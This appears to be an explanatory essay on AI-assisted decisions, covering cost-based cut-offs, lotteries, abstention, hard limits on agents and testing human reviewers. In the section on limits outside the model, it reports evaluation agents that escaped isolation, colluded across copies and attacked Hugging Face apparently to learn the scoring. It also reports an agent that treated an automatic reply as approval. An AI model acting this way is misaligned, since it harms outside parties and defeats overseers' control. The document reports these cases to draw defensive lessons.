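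Rules work poorly when an outcome depends on many interacting factors. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) examines the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, nearly 30% of which never reach a patient. Staff offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and it deteriorates while they wait for replies. To place a kidney that few patients would accept, staff sometimes skip those at the top of the list, which is unfair to them if someone would have accepted the kidney in the normal order.

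Doctors already have a summary score for donor kidneys, the KDPI, which could serve as a one-line rule. Among the better-quality kidneys in the test data, 4,944 were not accepted within the first 100 offers and 13,612 were. A learned model correctly identified 3,300 of the kidneys that were not accepted and wrongly sent 1,870 of the accepted ones out of sequence. A rule using the KDPI alone did worse on both counts, correctly identifying 2,815 and wrongly sending 2,981 out of sequence.

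Besides a hand-written rule or an unreadable model, designers can choose a trained model that people can read. Pollack and colleagues also trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that a doctor can follow. It was 78.8% accurate, compared with 81.5% for the best model and 73.9% for the KDPI. Because the tree's rules are readable, they could also use an AI agent to compare those rules with the medical literature and look for past habits that doctors should perhaps not repeat. They call this audit exploratory.

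In a mixed design, a model extracts the facts and fixed rules decide. For example, a model might read a claimant's payslips and tenancy agreement, and an ordinary program would then apply the legal income limit. The claimant can see which figure the office relied on and dispute it. But the model can still make errors, and if it reads five facts per claim, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, it gets all five right in only about 90% of claims.

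The office can catch many of these errors by running the rules on every plausible reading. If a smudged figure could be €1,140 or €1,190 and the limit is €1,500, the doubt doesn't matter. If it could be €1,490 or €1,940, a clerk should look at it. The design works less well when the "fact" is a judgement, such as whether somebody is making a serious effort to find work. A model that fills in that field has already decided the case, even though the rule applied afterwards makes the decision look mechanical.

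### Deriving a cut-off from costs

An office that uses a model's score needs a cut-off. Standard learning methods minimize the number of errors, which amounts to a cut-off of 0.5. That is right only if both kinds of error are equally bad. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the cut-off to use when one kind of error is worse than the other.

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a "false positive") and C_FN the cost of a missed fraud (a "false negative"). If the office acts against the claim, it makes a mistake only when the claim is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Acting is at least as good when

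(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN

and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, the cut-off is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as it may be when a cheap scan could reveal a deadly disease, the cut-off is 0.1. The cut-off depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so nobody has to value a false accusation in euros.

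The cut-off can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because this annoys the customer. It loses the whole amount by approving a fraudulent payment and earns 2% by approving a legitimate one. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 23% and a $1,000 payment at about 4%, so it may be right to refuse a large payment that is 95% likely to be legitimate.

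The formula needs calibrated probabilities. The invoice program that was right 85% of the time when it reported 97% would pass a cut-off of 0.9 that it should fail. A score may also be accurate for one population and badly wrong for another. Developers often train fraud models on a sample in which half the cases are fraudulent, because fraud is rare and they want enough examples. Elkan shows how to convert a probability *p* from a population where a share *b* of cases is fraudulent to one where the share is *b*′:

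*p*′ = *b*′ × (*p* − *pb*) / (*b* − *pb* + *b*′*p* − *bb*′)

With *b* = 0.5 and *b*′ = 0.01, a score of 90% becomes about 8%. The conversion assumes that fraudulent claims look the same in both populations, and that honest claims do too.

### When most flags are wrong

Because fraud is rare, a system with good test results can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims, 1% of them fraudulent, and its system catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and flags 5% of the honest ones.

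| | Claims | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Honest | 99,000 | 4,950 | 94,050 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,850 | 94,150 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags, about 15%, are correct. A vendor could still truthfully advertise that the system catches 90% of frauds and clears 95% of honest people.

If a missed fraud does one unit of harm and a false accusation does nine, treating every flag as an accusation does 4,950 × 9 + 100 = 44,650 units of harm, while ignoring fraud altogether does 1,000. To catch the same 900 frauds with at least nine in ten flags correct, the system could flag no more than 100 honest people, about 0.1% of them.

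The same flags may justify a milder step. Suppose the office only sends a letter asking for a missing payslip, and bothering an honest claimant this way is a tenth as bad as missing a fraud. The cut-off for sending the letter is then a fraud probability of 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, and the average flagged claim is above it. The office can therefore use one model to send letters at 9% and stop payments only at 90%.

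Limited staff may force an agency to set a higher cut-off than its ethical priorities suggest. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, compute one cut-off from the weights an organisation gives to missed cases, false alarms and differences between groups, and another that keeps the number of cases within capacity. The organisation uses the higher of the two. Capacity determined the result in more than 80% of the configurations they tested, but that share depends on which configurations they chose, so it doesn't show how often capacity sets the cut-off in practice. Their rule also means that an agency with spare investigators should not lower the cut-off just to give them more cases.

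Singh and colleagues apply one cut-off to everyone. Separate cut-offs for different groups can even out error rates, but the researchers point out that US law forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests and restricts them in lending.

### Who should set the costs

The nine-to-one ratio expresses how much an organisation minds wronging an honest person compared with losing money to a dishonest one. No dataset contains this ratio, and people who agree on every probability may disagree about it. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) accordingly treats the trade-off as a stable preference of the institution, separate from the forecasts.

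Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, makes the same point about the risk scores that help determine who stays in jail in the United States. It regards the thresholds between risk categories as policy choices that should follow from stated aims and public input. If lawmakers want to reduce mass incarceration, for example, they should set thresholds that put fewer people in the higher categories.

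Data scientists can calculate the cut-off once they have the ratio, but whoever is accountable for the decisions should set the ratio. For a benefits office that means the legislature or a minister, and for a bank its senior management. People who would bear the errors should have a say too, because people can value the same outcomes differently, as doctors and patients tend to do with medical outcomes. It makes sense to publish the ratio, the cut-off and the expected number of false alarms together, because most readers would learn very little from "0.9" alone. Some officials will worry about helping cheats, which is a good reason to keep the details of the model confidential, but publishing the cut-off gives little help to cheats who can't see their own scores.

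Many organisations have a cut-off but no stated ratio, and they can find the ratio their cut-off implies by running the formula backwards. A lender that refuses applicants at a 5% probability of default is acting as if a bad loan were 19 times as bad as turning away a good customer. Its managers can then say whether they agree with that ratio. The standard cut-off of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad, which is why *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) replaces it with one calculated from the formula for security alerts. It also sends alerts just below the cut-off to an analyst if the model is very uncertain about them.

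### Drawing lots in close cases

A cut-off of 0.9 treats scores of 0.89 and 0.91 differently, although few models are accurate enough to separate such cases. When an organisation is allocating something scarce, such as places on a training course, it could draw lots among the cases close to the cut-off.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, base their case on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, one with a 51% chance of survival and the other with 49%. If the hospital always chooses the first, the second has no chance despite an almost equal claim. A lottery weighted by the strength of each claim gives both a chance. Jain and colleagues add that the estimates are uncertain, so a strict ranking repeats its mistakes on the same people. If ten lenders share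 one model and each draws lots separately near its cut-off, fewer good applicants will be refused by all ten.

Researchers used Swiss unemployment records to test how much accuracy is lost when some places are allocated by lot. The aim was to select people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When they selected the quarter of people with the highest scores, about 63% were correctly chosen. When they instead gave half the places to the people with the highest scores and drew lots for the rest among people near the cut-off, that figure fell by 0.8 percentage points. In another version, they drew lots where retrained models disagreed about who belonged in the top quarter. With one type of model, this version allocated about a third of the places by lot and lowered the figure by only 0.2 points.

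A lottery helps when several organisations use one. In simulations with three or more organisations, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by more than 20% when they used a lottery that reduced the expected benefit by about 2%.

Brad Hooker argued against Broome that a weighted lottery will sometimes give the good to someone with a very weak claim. If one patient has a 99% chance of survival and another 1%, it would be a serious injustice for the second to win the kidney. Jain and colleagues accept this, so they propose leaving the clearest cases out of the draw. They also reject lotteries in criminal justice, because defendants do not compete with one another for a limited supply of acquittals. The same reasoning rules out lotteries for fraud accusations.

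According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), research funders including the European Research Council, the British Academy and others have drawn lots among all proposals above a quality threshold. This means a clearly weaker proposal can win while a stronger one loses.

Lotteries can also bring back the arbitrariness they are meant to remove, because a small difference may decide who gets into the draw. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, examined reviews from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation. Under existing lottery designs, changing one review score by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.

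They propose that a candidate's chance of selection rise linearly with the score, from zero for weak candidates to certainty for strong ones. In their example, four candidates compete for two places, and a candidate's chance is twice the score minus 0.6, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Scores of 0.4 and 0.7 give chances of 20% and 80%, while the weakest candidate has no chance and the strongest is certain of a place. A slightly different review changes the chances only slightly. This works if the distances between scores are meaningful. If a funder trusts only the order of the scores, Goldberg and colleagues recommend another method.

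A lottery among people who score near the cut-off does not help someone the model has badly misjudged, because that person's score is far from the cut-off. A lottery among people about whom retrained models disagree can include some of these people, but not those whom every version misjudges in the same way.

### Referring doubtful cases to a person

When a person can examine a case, the system has a third option besides yes and no, which is to abstain. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, gave the standard rule for this, known as Chow's rule. Acting on an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_error, and referral costs C_review. The system should therefore act only if

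*p* ≥ 1 − C_review / C_error

If an error is as costly as ten reviews, the system should decide alone at 90% or above.

When the two kinds of error have different costs, there are two thresholds. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives a policy that gives an automatic no to low scores, an automatic yes to high scores and manual review to those in between. Suppose again that a missed fraud costs 1, a false accusation costs 9 and a review costs 0.2. The office should automatically clear a claim if the probability of fraud is below 0.2, automatically act against it if the probability is above about 0.98, and otherwise refer it for review. Without reviewers, the threshold for accusing people would be 0.9. If a review cost 0.9 or more, no claim would be worth referring.

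This calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right, but evidence on human review shows that reviewers make mistakes. These mistakes make a referral less valuable, so fewer cases are worth referring.

A system usually makes more errors per case when it decides more of the cases. The 1,000 scanned invoices from the calibration example show this trade-off. The last two columns give the total cost in units of one manual check, assuming the checks find every error.

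| The program decides | Invoices decided | Wrong | Error rate | Cost if an error equals 3 checks | Cost if an error equals 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Confidence above 90% | 400 | 60 | 15% | 780 | 900 |
| Above 80% | 600 | 112 | 19% | 736 | 960 |
| Above 70% | 800 | 172 | 22% | 716 | 1,060 |
| All | 1,000 | 245 | 25% | 735 | 1,225 |

If an error costs as much as three checks, the office keeps its total cost lowest by letting the program decide 800 invoices. If an error costs as much as five checks, the best number is 400. Chow's rule sets the cut-off in the second case at 80% confidence. If the office applied that cut-off to the program's uncorrected confidence, it would let the program decide 600 invoices and would pay the cost of 960 checks instead of 900, because the program was right on only 74% of the invoices it rated between 80% and 90%.

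*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured the same effect on Portuguese-language test items, assuming that an error costs as much as ten reviews. For a well-calibrated model, the formula's cut-off of 0.9 gave a cost of 0.248 per item, close to the lowest achievable cost of 0.234. For a poorly calibrated model, the same cut-off gave a cost of 0.99, almost as much as if the company had reviewed every item. Correcting that model's confidence scores reduced the cost to 0.79. When an error costs as much as a hundred reviews, the cut-off rises to 0.99, and too few errors remain above it to estimate their rate reliably.

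*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) adds that an uncertainty score can be useful even if it ranks errors imperfectly, as long as it allows an acceptable balance between errors and referrals, given how bad each is considered to be. When an error went from being counted as half as bad as a referral to 20 times as bad, the best policy changed from accepting every prediction to referring many of them.

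Pollack and colleagues use a stricter rule for kidneys. Their system keeps a kidney in the normal queue if the probability of early acceptance is above two-thirds, but abstains if the 99% confidence interval includes two-thirds, because the uncertainty could then change the decision. Two readable models each apply this test, and the system refers a kidney if both abstain or if their decisions conflict. The system made a decision on 93.5% of 21,574 test kidneys and referred the other 6.5%.

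The interval describes how precisely the data establish the acceptance rate for a group of similar kidneys, so 93.5% is not the share of kidneys whose outcome was certain. If the rate is known to lie between 70% and 74%, the system decides, although more than a quarter of those kidneys will not be accepted early. It abstains when too little is known about the rate, not because individual outcomes depend on chance. A human reviewer may be able to reduce that uncertainty, but the study did not test this because a more complex model decided the referred kidneys.

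### Training a model to stop

Developers can also train a system to recognise when to stop. Rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, so *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward *c* for a safe fallback, such as "I don't know". A correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0, and *c* lies between them. The value of *c* works like a cut-off. If it is 0.4, answering earns a higher average reward than the fallback only when the model has more than a 40% chance of being right.

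The obvious way to train with this reward often fails. In a maze where a program could try for the goal or retreat to an easily reached safe square, standard methods with *c* at 0.3 or more soon produced a program that always retreated. With *c* at 0.1 it stopped retreating. Once a program almost always does the same thing, it has hardly any other results to learn from. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise a different quantity:

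(1 − *c*) × log(probability of success) + *c* × log(1 − probability of error)

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so there is always strong pressure to try the task again.

On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, this reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. Since the ordinary model solved at most about a fifth of the problems, the cautious one must have declined to answer most of them, and roughly a third of the answers it did give were probably wrong. Someone checking the answers would have far fewer errors to catch, but would still need to check. The language models in these experiments were also small.

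### Do language models decline unanswerable questions?

Some questions have no good answer, however capable the model is. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. They tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that lacked essential information, rested on a false premise or had no known answer.

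Abstention results ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a medical set. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. These models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Instructions that encouraged abstention helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such instructions fix the underlying weakness. Excessive caution was less of a problem, since models that abstained were usually right to do so.

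The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, but later work still points to a gap between models' internal signals and what they write. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signals of whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain accordingly. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, some of them newer. It gave each question a score meant to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and some unanswerable ones still scored on the answering side.

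None of these studies covers the leading commercial models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether those models still have the problem. A company can test its own system by taking questions the system answers well, removing the document or figure that contains each answer, and counting how often the system flags that the information is missing.

### Limits outside the model

A model that has learned to stop may still fail to stop. It may also misread an instruction or not follow it, as happened with GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulated security exercise. A model told "do not issue refunds above €25" may therefore still try to issue a larger one. If the payment program itself rejects larger refunds, the limit holds whatever the model outputs.

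In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of it and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring worked.

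The agents caused harm without a malicious user, so screening user requests isn't enough. The isolation, which was one of the safeguards, failed. An operator should therefore test the barriers around a model as thoroughly as the model itself, and keep records that would reveal a breach before the victim reports it.

Freeths advises companies to define what a system that carries out actions may do and what requires human review. For an online shop's customer-service agent, the list might look like this:

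| Action | Limit that other software enforces |
|---|---|
| Read an order | Only orders of the customer in the conversation |
| Refund up to €25 | Automatic, once per order, at most €2,000 a day in total |
| Refund above €25 | A member of staff approves the payee and the amount |
| Close an account | Takes effect after seven days, and staff can cancel it |
| Change bank details | The agent has no access |

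Chow's rule helps to set the refund limit. If the agent wrongly grants 4% of refunds and a staff check costs €2, a check pays for itself on refunds above €50, because 4% of €50 is €2. If tests show only that the rate is between 2% and 8%, the break-even point is between €25 and €100, and a cautious shop would start with a limit of €25.

The daily cap limits the shop's losses from automatic refunds to €2,000, even if these estimates are badly wrong. The cap has to cover all agents together. If the shop ran 1,200 copies of the agent and gave each its own €2,000 cap, it could lose €2.4 million a day. A cap will also block legitimate refunds on some busy days, so a manager needs a quick way to raise it, and the agent must not have access to that setting.

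Delays and backups help where a cap doesn't apply. An agent can prepare an email for someone to send, move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, or work on a copy of a database. Arora and colleagues suggest fallbacks for agents, including handing the task to another model and undoing the agent's changes, though undoing them is possible only if the system keeps earlier versions. An action that software can undo may still do lasting harm. A benefits office can restore a stopped payment within a minute of discovering the error, but by then the claimant may have missed a rent payment.

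A person should approve actions that are serious and hard to undo before the system takes them. The approval should apply to one exact action, so that an agent with permission to pay €400 to one supplier cannot pay €4,000 or pay a different supplier. Silence should count as refusal, and so should an automatic reply like the one that Astra sometimes took for approval in the AISI exercise. Requests also have to be rare enough for someone to read them. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and asks about each, reviewing them at one minute each takes more than 16 hours. If it asks only about the most serious 1%, the reviews take ten minutes, and the shop can spend longer on each.

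## Making human review effective

Many organisations have a person check an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. This reduces errors only if the reviewer overrules the system when it is wrong and accepts its output when it is right, so a reviewer who approves every output prevents no errors.

Reviewers may approve too much because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, suggests that this happens because a computer's recommendation can seem rational or even infallible, and because officials who follow it may feel less responsible for the result. He also quotes a warning that people often "rubber stamp" automated decisions because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the case.

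Experts are susceptible to automation bias too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans, each shown with a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. They had deliberately made 12 of these grades wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggested grade was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

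People can also trust a system too little. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people who had seen a forecasting program make a mistake discounted its later forecasts, even when it did better than the human alternative.

### An experiment in university admissions

Lee and colleagues tested how much a score influenced experienced admissions staff at a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions season. The university no longer required standardised test results, and applications were rising. It wanted a score to help admissions officers decide which files to read first and avoid overlooking strong applicants.

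The researchers trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models ranked applicants about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.869 and 0.878 on 2020–21 applications that were not used in training. Officers saw the prediction as a decile, a score from 1 to 10. The two models gave different deciles to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, mostly those in the middle of the range. The average difference across all applicants was about one and a half deciles.

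For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see. Neither model was clearly better, so this avoided the ethical problem of deliberately lowering some applicants' scores. Officers did not know which model a score came from, and could admit or reject anyone regardless of the score. The models disagreed on 14,305 applicants, and among these the researchers could compare those whose officers saw the higher score with those whose officers saw the lower one.

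| Applicants | Number | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.5% | 4.2% | 0.3 points |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.3% | 3.7% | 0.6 points |
| All | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.4 points |

The overall difference was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little influence on who got in. They can rule out an average effect much larger than one percentage point. But these applicants had only about a 4% chance of admission, so a one-point effect would still raise that chance by a quarter.

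Lee and colleagues report no consistent relationship between the size of the effect and the gap between the two scores, although one would expect a larger gap to have a larger effect. However, the signs in half of their breakdown appear to be reversed. For example, where Model 1's score was three deciles higher, officers admitted 5.3% of applicants when they saw the higher score and 1.6% when they saw the lower one, yet the paper lists this as a negative effect. Recalculating from the paper's admission rates and combining all gaps of two to six deciles gives about 4.2% with the higher score and 3.1% with the lower, a difference of 1.1 percentage points with a margin of error of about 0.8. This evidence is weak, because regrouping data after the fact often produces such patterns, and at a gap of five deciles officers admitted fewer applicants when they saw the higher score. But it is a good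 reason to repeat the experiment before concluding that large disagreements don't matter.

The experiment also can't show how officers used the scores. Officers may have given the scores little attention, or taken them seriously while allowing for some imprecision. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores affected decisions. But the models predict the officers' own decisions, so the same pattern would appear even if nobody had looked at the scores.

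Several features of the setting limit how far the result applies elsewhere. The officers were experienced, and the applicants' files contained recommendation letters the models had never seen. The university presented the score as a rough guide and attached no automatic cut-off to it. A clerk who sees only the word "fraud" and has three minutes per case works under very different conditions. The data also come from one university and from models trained on its past decisions.

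Most importantly, the experiment did not test whether officers would notice a wrong score, because both scores were reasonable. Lee and colleagues warn against reading the result as a general endorsement of human review.

### What other studies found

Lee and colleagues also summarise research from courts, child welfare and education. The closest parallel is a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues (2023), *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, in which a judge received a risk score for some arrested people but not others. They found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards.

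Risk scores influenced judges in Virginia, according to *Algorithmic risk assessments in the hands of humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024). Defendants with higher scores received longer sentences, and those with lower scores received shorter ones. However, judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. The public safety gains that the tool's designers had expected did not appear.

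Child-welfare screening provides more direct evidence that reviewers can catch errors. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score when they decide whether a report about a child needs investigation. For a time, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. In *A case for humans-in-the-loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

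*How child welfare workers reduce racial disparities in algorithmic decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with those the county would have made by following the algorithm alone. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation, and workers reduced it to nine. A smaller gap does not by itself show that the individual decisions were better.

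A bail reform in Kentucky used risk scores to set a recommended default for bail. In *If you give a judge a risk score*, Albright (2019) found that judges overruled the default in favour of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Their discretion therefore widened the racial gap in pretrial detention.

Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested human monitoring experimentally in *Putting a human in the loop*. People were more willing to use automated decisions if a human could intervene, but the interventions made the decisions less accurate. The monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

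*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more gains. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they are weak evidence of how people work with current models.

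### Why the results differ

The studies by Lee and colleagues and by Imai and colleagues tested whether a score changed decisions. A judge who ignores a score is neither misled nor helped by it. De-Arteaga and colleagues came closer to measuring whether reviewers can tell a good score from a bad one, which they must be able to do for their review to work as a safeguard.

Reviewers also need information that the model lacks, so that they have grounds to disagree with it. Admissions officers have letters that the model doesn't, and hotline workers know what the caller said. Lee and colleagues also cite a study of student advisers at Georgia State University, which estimates that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on knowledge from outside the algorithm. A reviewer who sees only the data the model has already used can do little except redo its calculation less accurately.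 This would help explain why adding a person made results worse where the AI was better than the person.

Judges in Kentucky had both knowledge and authority, but they used that authority unequally. Reviewers who are free to overrule a system can act on their prejudices as well as their knowledge, so an organisation should examine the cases where staff overruled the system as closely as those where they followed it.

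These explanations are plausible but uncertain. The studies differ in profession, country, task and time pressure, so comparing them cannot show which condition made the difference. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) varied how long people had to make AI-assisted decisions. Laboratory experiments like this can isolate one condition, but they leave out much of what surrounds a real decision. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which features of the admissions office kept the scores' influence small.

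### Does it help to show uncertainty?

In *Effect of confidence and explanation on accuracy and trust calibration in AI-assisted decision making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people relied more on an AI system when it displayed high confidence and less when it displayed low confidence, but their decisions did not become more accurate. A low confidence score gives a reviewer reason to be careful, but does not provide the right answer.

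Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between experiments that showed the AI's confidence and those that did not. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, people answered medical questions with help from a language model, and when its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", they agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. They could act on the warning because they could also look at other sources.

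Showing reviewers a program's uncertainty therefore probably helps when the estimate of uncertainty is accurate and they can act on it. An overconfident program gives reviewers false reassurance. In the admissions experiment, officers who saw a score of 7 did not know that an equally good model might have given a 4. If they had seen both scores, they would have known that the 7 was a weak guide to that applicant, though the researchers did not test whether this would have changed their decisions.

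### Organising the review

Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see a score can reduce its influence. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar methods in *To Trust or to Think*. With these methods, people followed wrong advice less often than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away, but they disliked the ones that helped most.

This can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing its advice were less likely to agree with the system, whether it was right or wrong. The method therefore suits tasks in which reviewers are at least as good as the system. It also takes longer, because the reviewer has to work through the whole case. An office that doesn't have time to do this for every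 case could do it for one in ten, chosen at random, and compare the results with those of ordinary review.

Reviewers need evidence that did not come from the system. For a fraud flag, this could be the original payslip or a phone call to the employer. In the Fargo case, it could have been Lipps's bank records. A summary from the same model is no substitute, because it may repeat the error that led to the flag.

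Managers can estimate how much time reviewers have for each case by dividing their total working hours by the number of cases. Two people who share 240 flags in an eight-hour day have four minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, they can review only 48 a day between them. The office must then hire more reviewers, flag fewer cases or accept that most reviews will be superficial. Extra time improves a review only if the file contains useful information.

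Even a reviewer who spots an error may hesitate to overrule the system. Many offices unintentionally discourage overruling, for example by requiring a written reason for rejecting a flag but none for accepting it. Staff then save time by agreeing, and if the decision turns out badly they can blame the software. An office can remove this incentive by asking for a short reason in both cases and by not setting targets for how often staff should agree with the system.

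### Testing reviewers with planted errors

If reviewers approve 98% of a system's outputs, the system may be nearly always right, or the reviewers may be approving them without reading them. An organisation can find out which by planting known errors among the cases that reviewers receive. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags to check whether staff notice them.

A benefits office could take past claims whose correct outcome it knows, attach a wrong output to each, and mix them into the queue over several weeks. Staff should know that the office runs these tests, but not which cases are planted. The software must stop a planted error from affecting a real payment.

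Suppose reviewers catch 70 of 200 planted errors. Their catch rate is 35%, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 200) ≈ 0.066

or about 7 percentage points. The true rate for errors of this kind is therefore probably between 28% and 42%. If the office had planted only 20 errors and reviewers had caught seven, the margin would be about 21 points, too wide to tell a poor process from a reasonable one.

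Reviewers may be much worse at catching one kind of error than the average suggests. If half of the 200 errors were wrong amounts and half were payments to the wrong person, reviewers might have caught 60 of the wrong amounts but only 10 of the payments to the wrong person. In that case, the office should redesign the identity check before it works on amounts.

A reviewer who rejected every case would catch all 200 errors, so the office must also count how often reviewers overrule correct outputs. If 5% of outputs are wrong, and reviewers catch 35% of those but overrule 2% of the correct ones, they introduce slightly more errors than they remove.

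Planted errors should resemble real ones in kind and frequency. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. An office whose system errs in 1% of cases would therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch real errors if it planted errors in every fifth case. Planting them at a realistic rate takes longer, since reviewers must go through about 20,000 cases to encounter 200 errors at a rate of 1%.

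Adding a second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. If each catches 35% of errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.65², or about 58%. If both miss the same errors, the rate stays at 35%. An office can measure how much their mistakes overlap by giving both reviewers the same planted cases.

A vendor's promise of human review does not replace such a test. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* describes a security company that advertises that a certified analyst validates every finding from its AI agents. A buyer should ask how many wrong findings the analysts catch.

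### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. The EU has postponed these duties, and they will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Providers will have to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

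- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers are responsible for building some of them into the system, and deployers for carrying out others. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

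Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every output, but it is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a person by their face in camera footage. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this rule if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

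Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do, but doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, since people who know about a bias may still have it. A provider could meet much of Article 14 with a clear interface, a manual and a stop button, even if the deployer's reviewers miss two out of three errors. Testing reviewers with planted errors would give a regulator better evidence of whether oversight is effective.

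### Financial supervisors' doubts

The International Organisation of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together securities regulators, published guidance for supervisors on 25 May 2026. The guidance is non-binding and covers everything from older machine learning to AI agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026). A law firm's bulletin on Mondaq sets out the guidance's four levels of human involvement. The last column of the table follows from the definitions.

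| Level | Who decides whether to act | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | A person, who may use or ignore the system's recommendation | No action follows |
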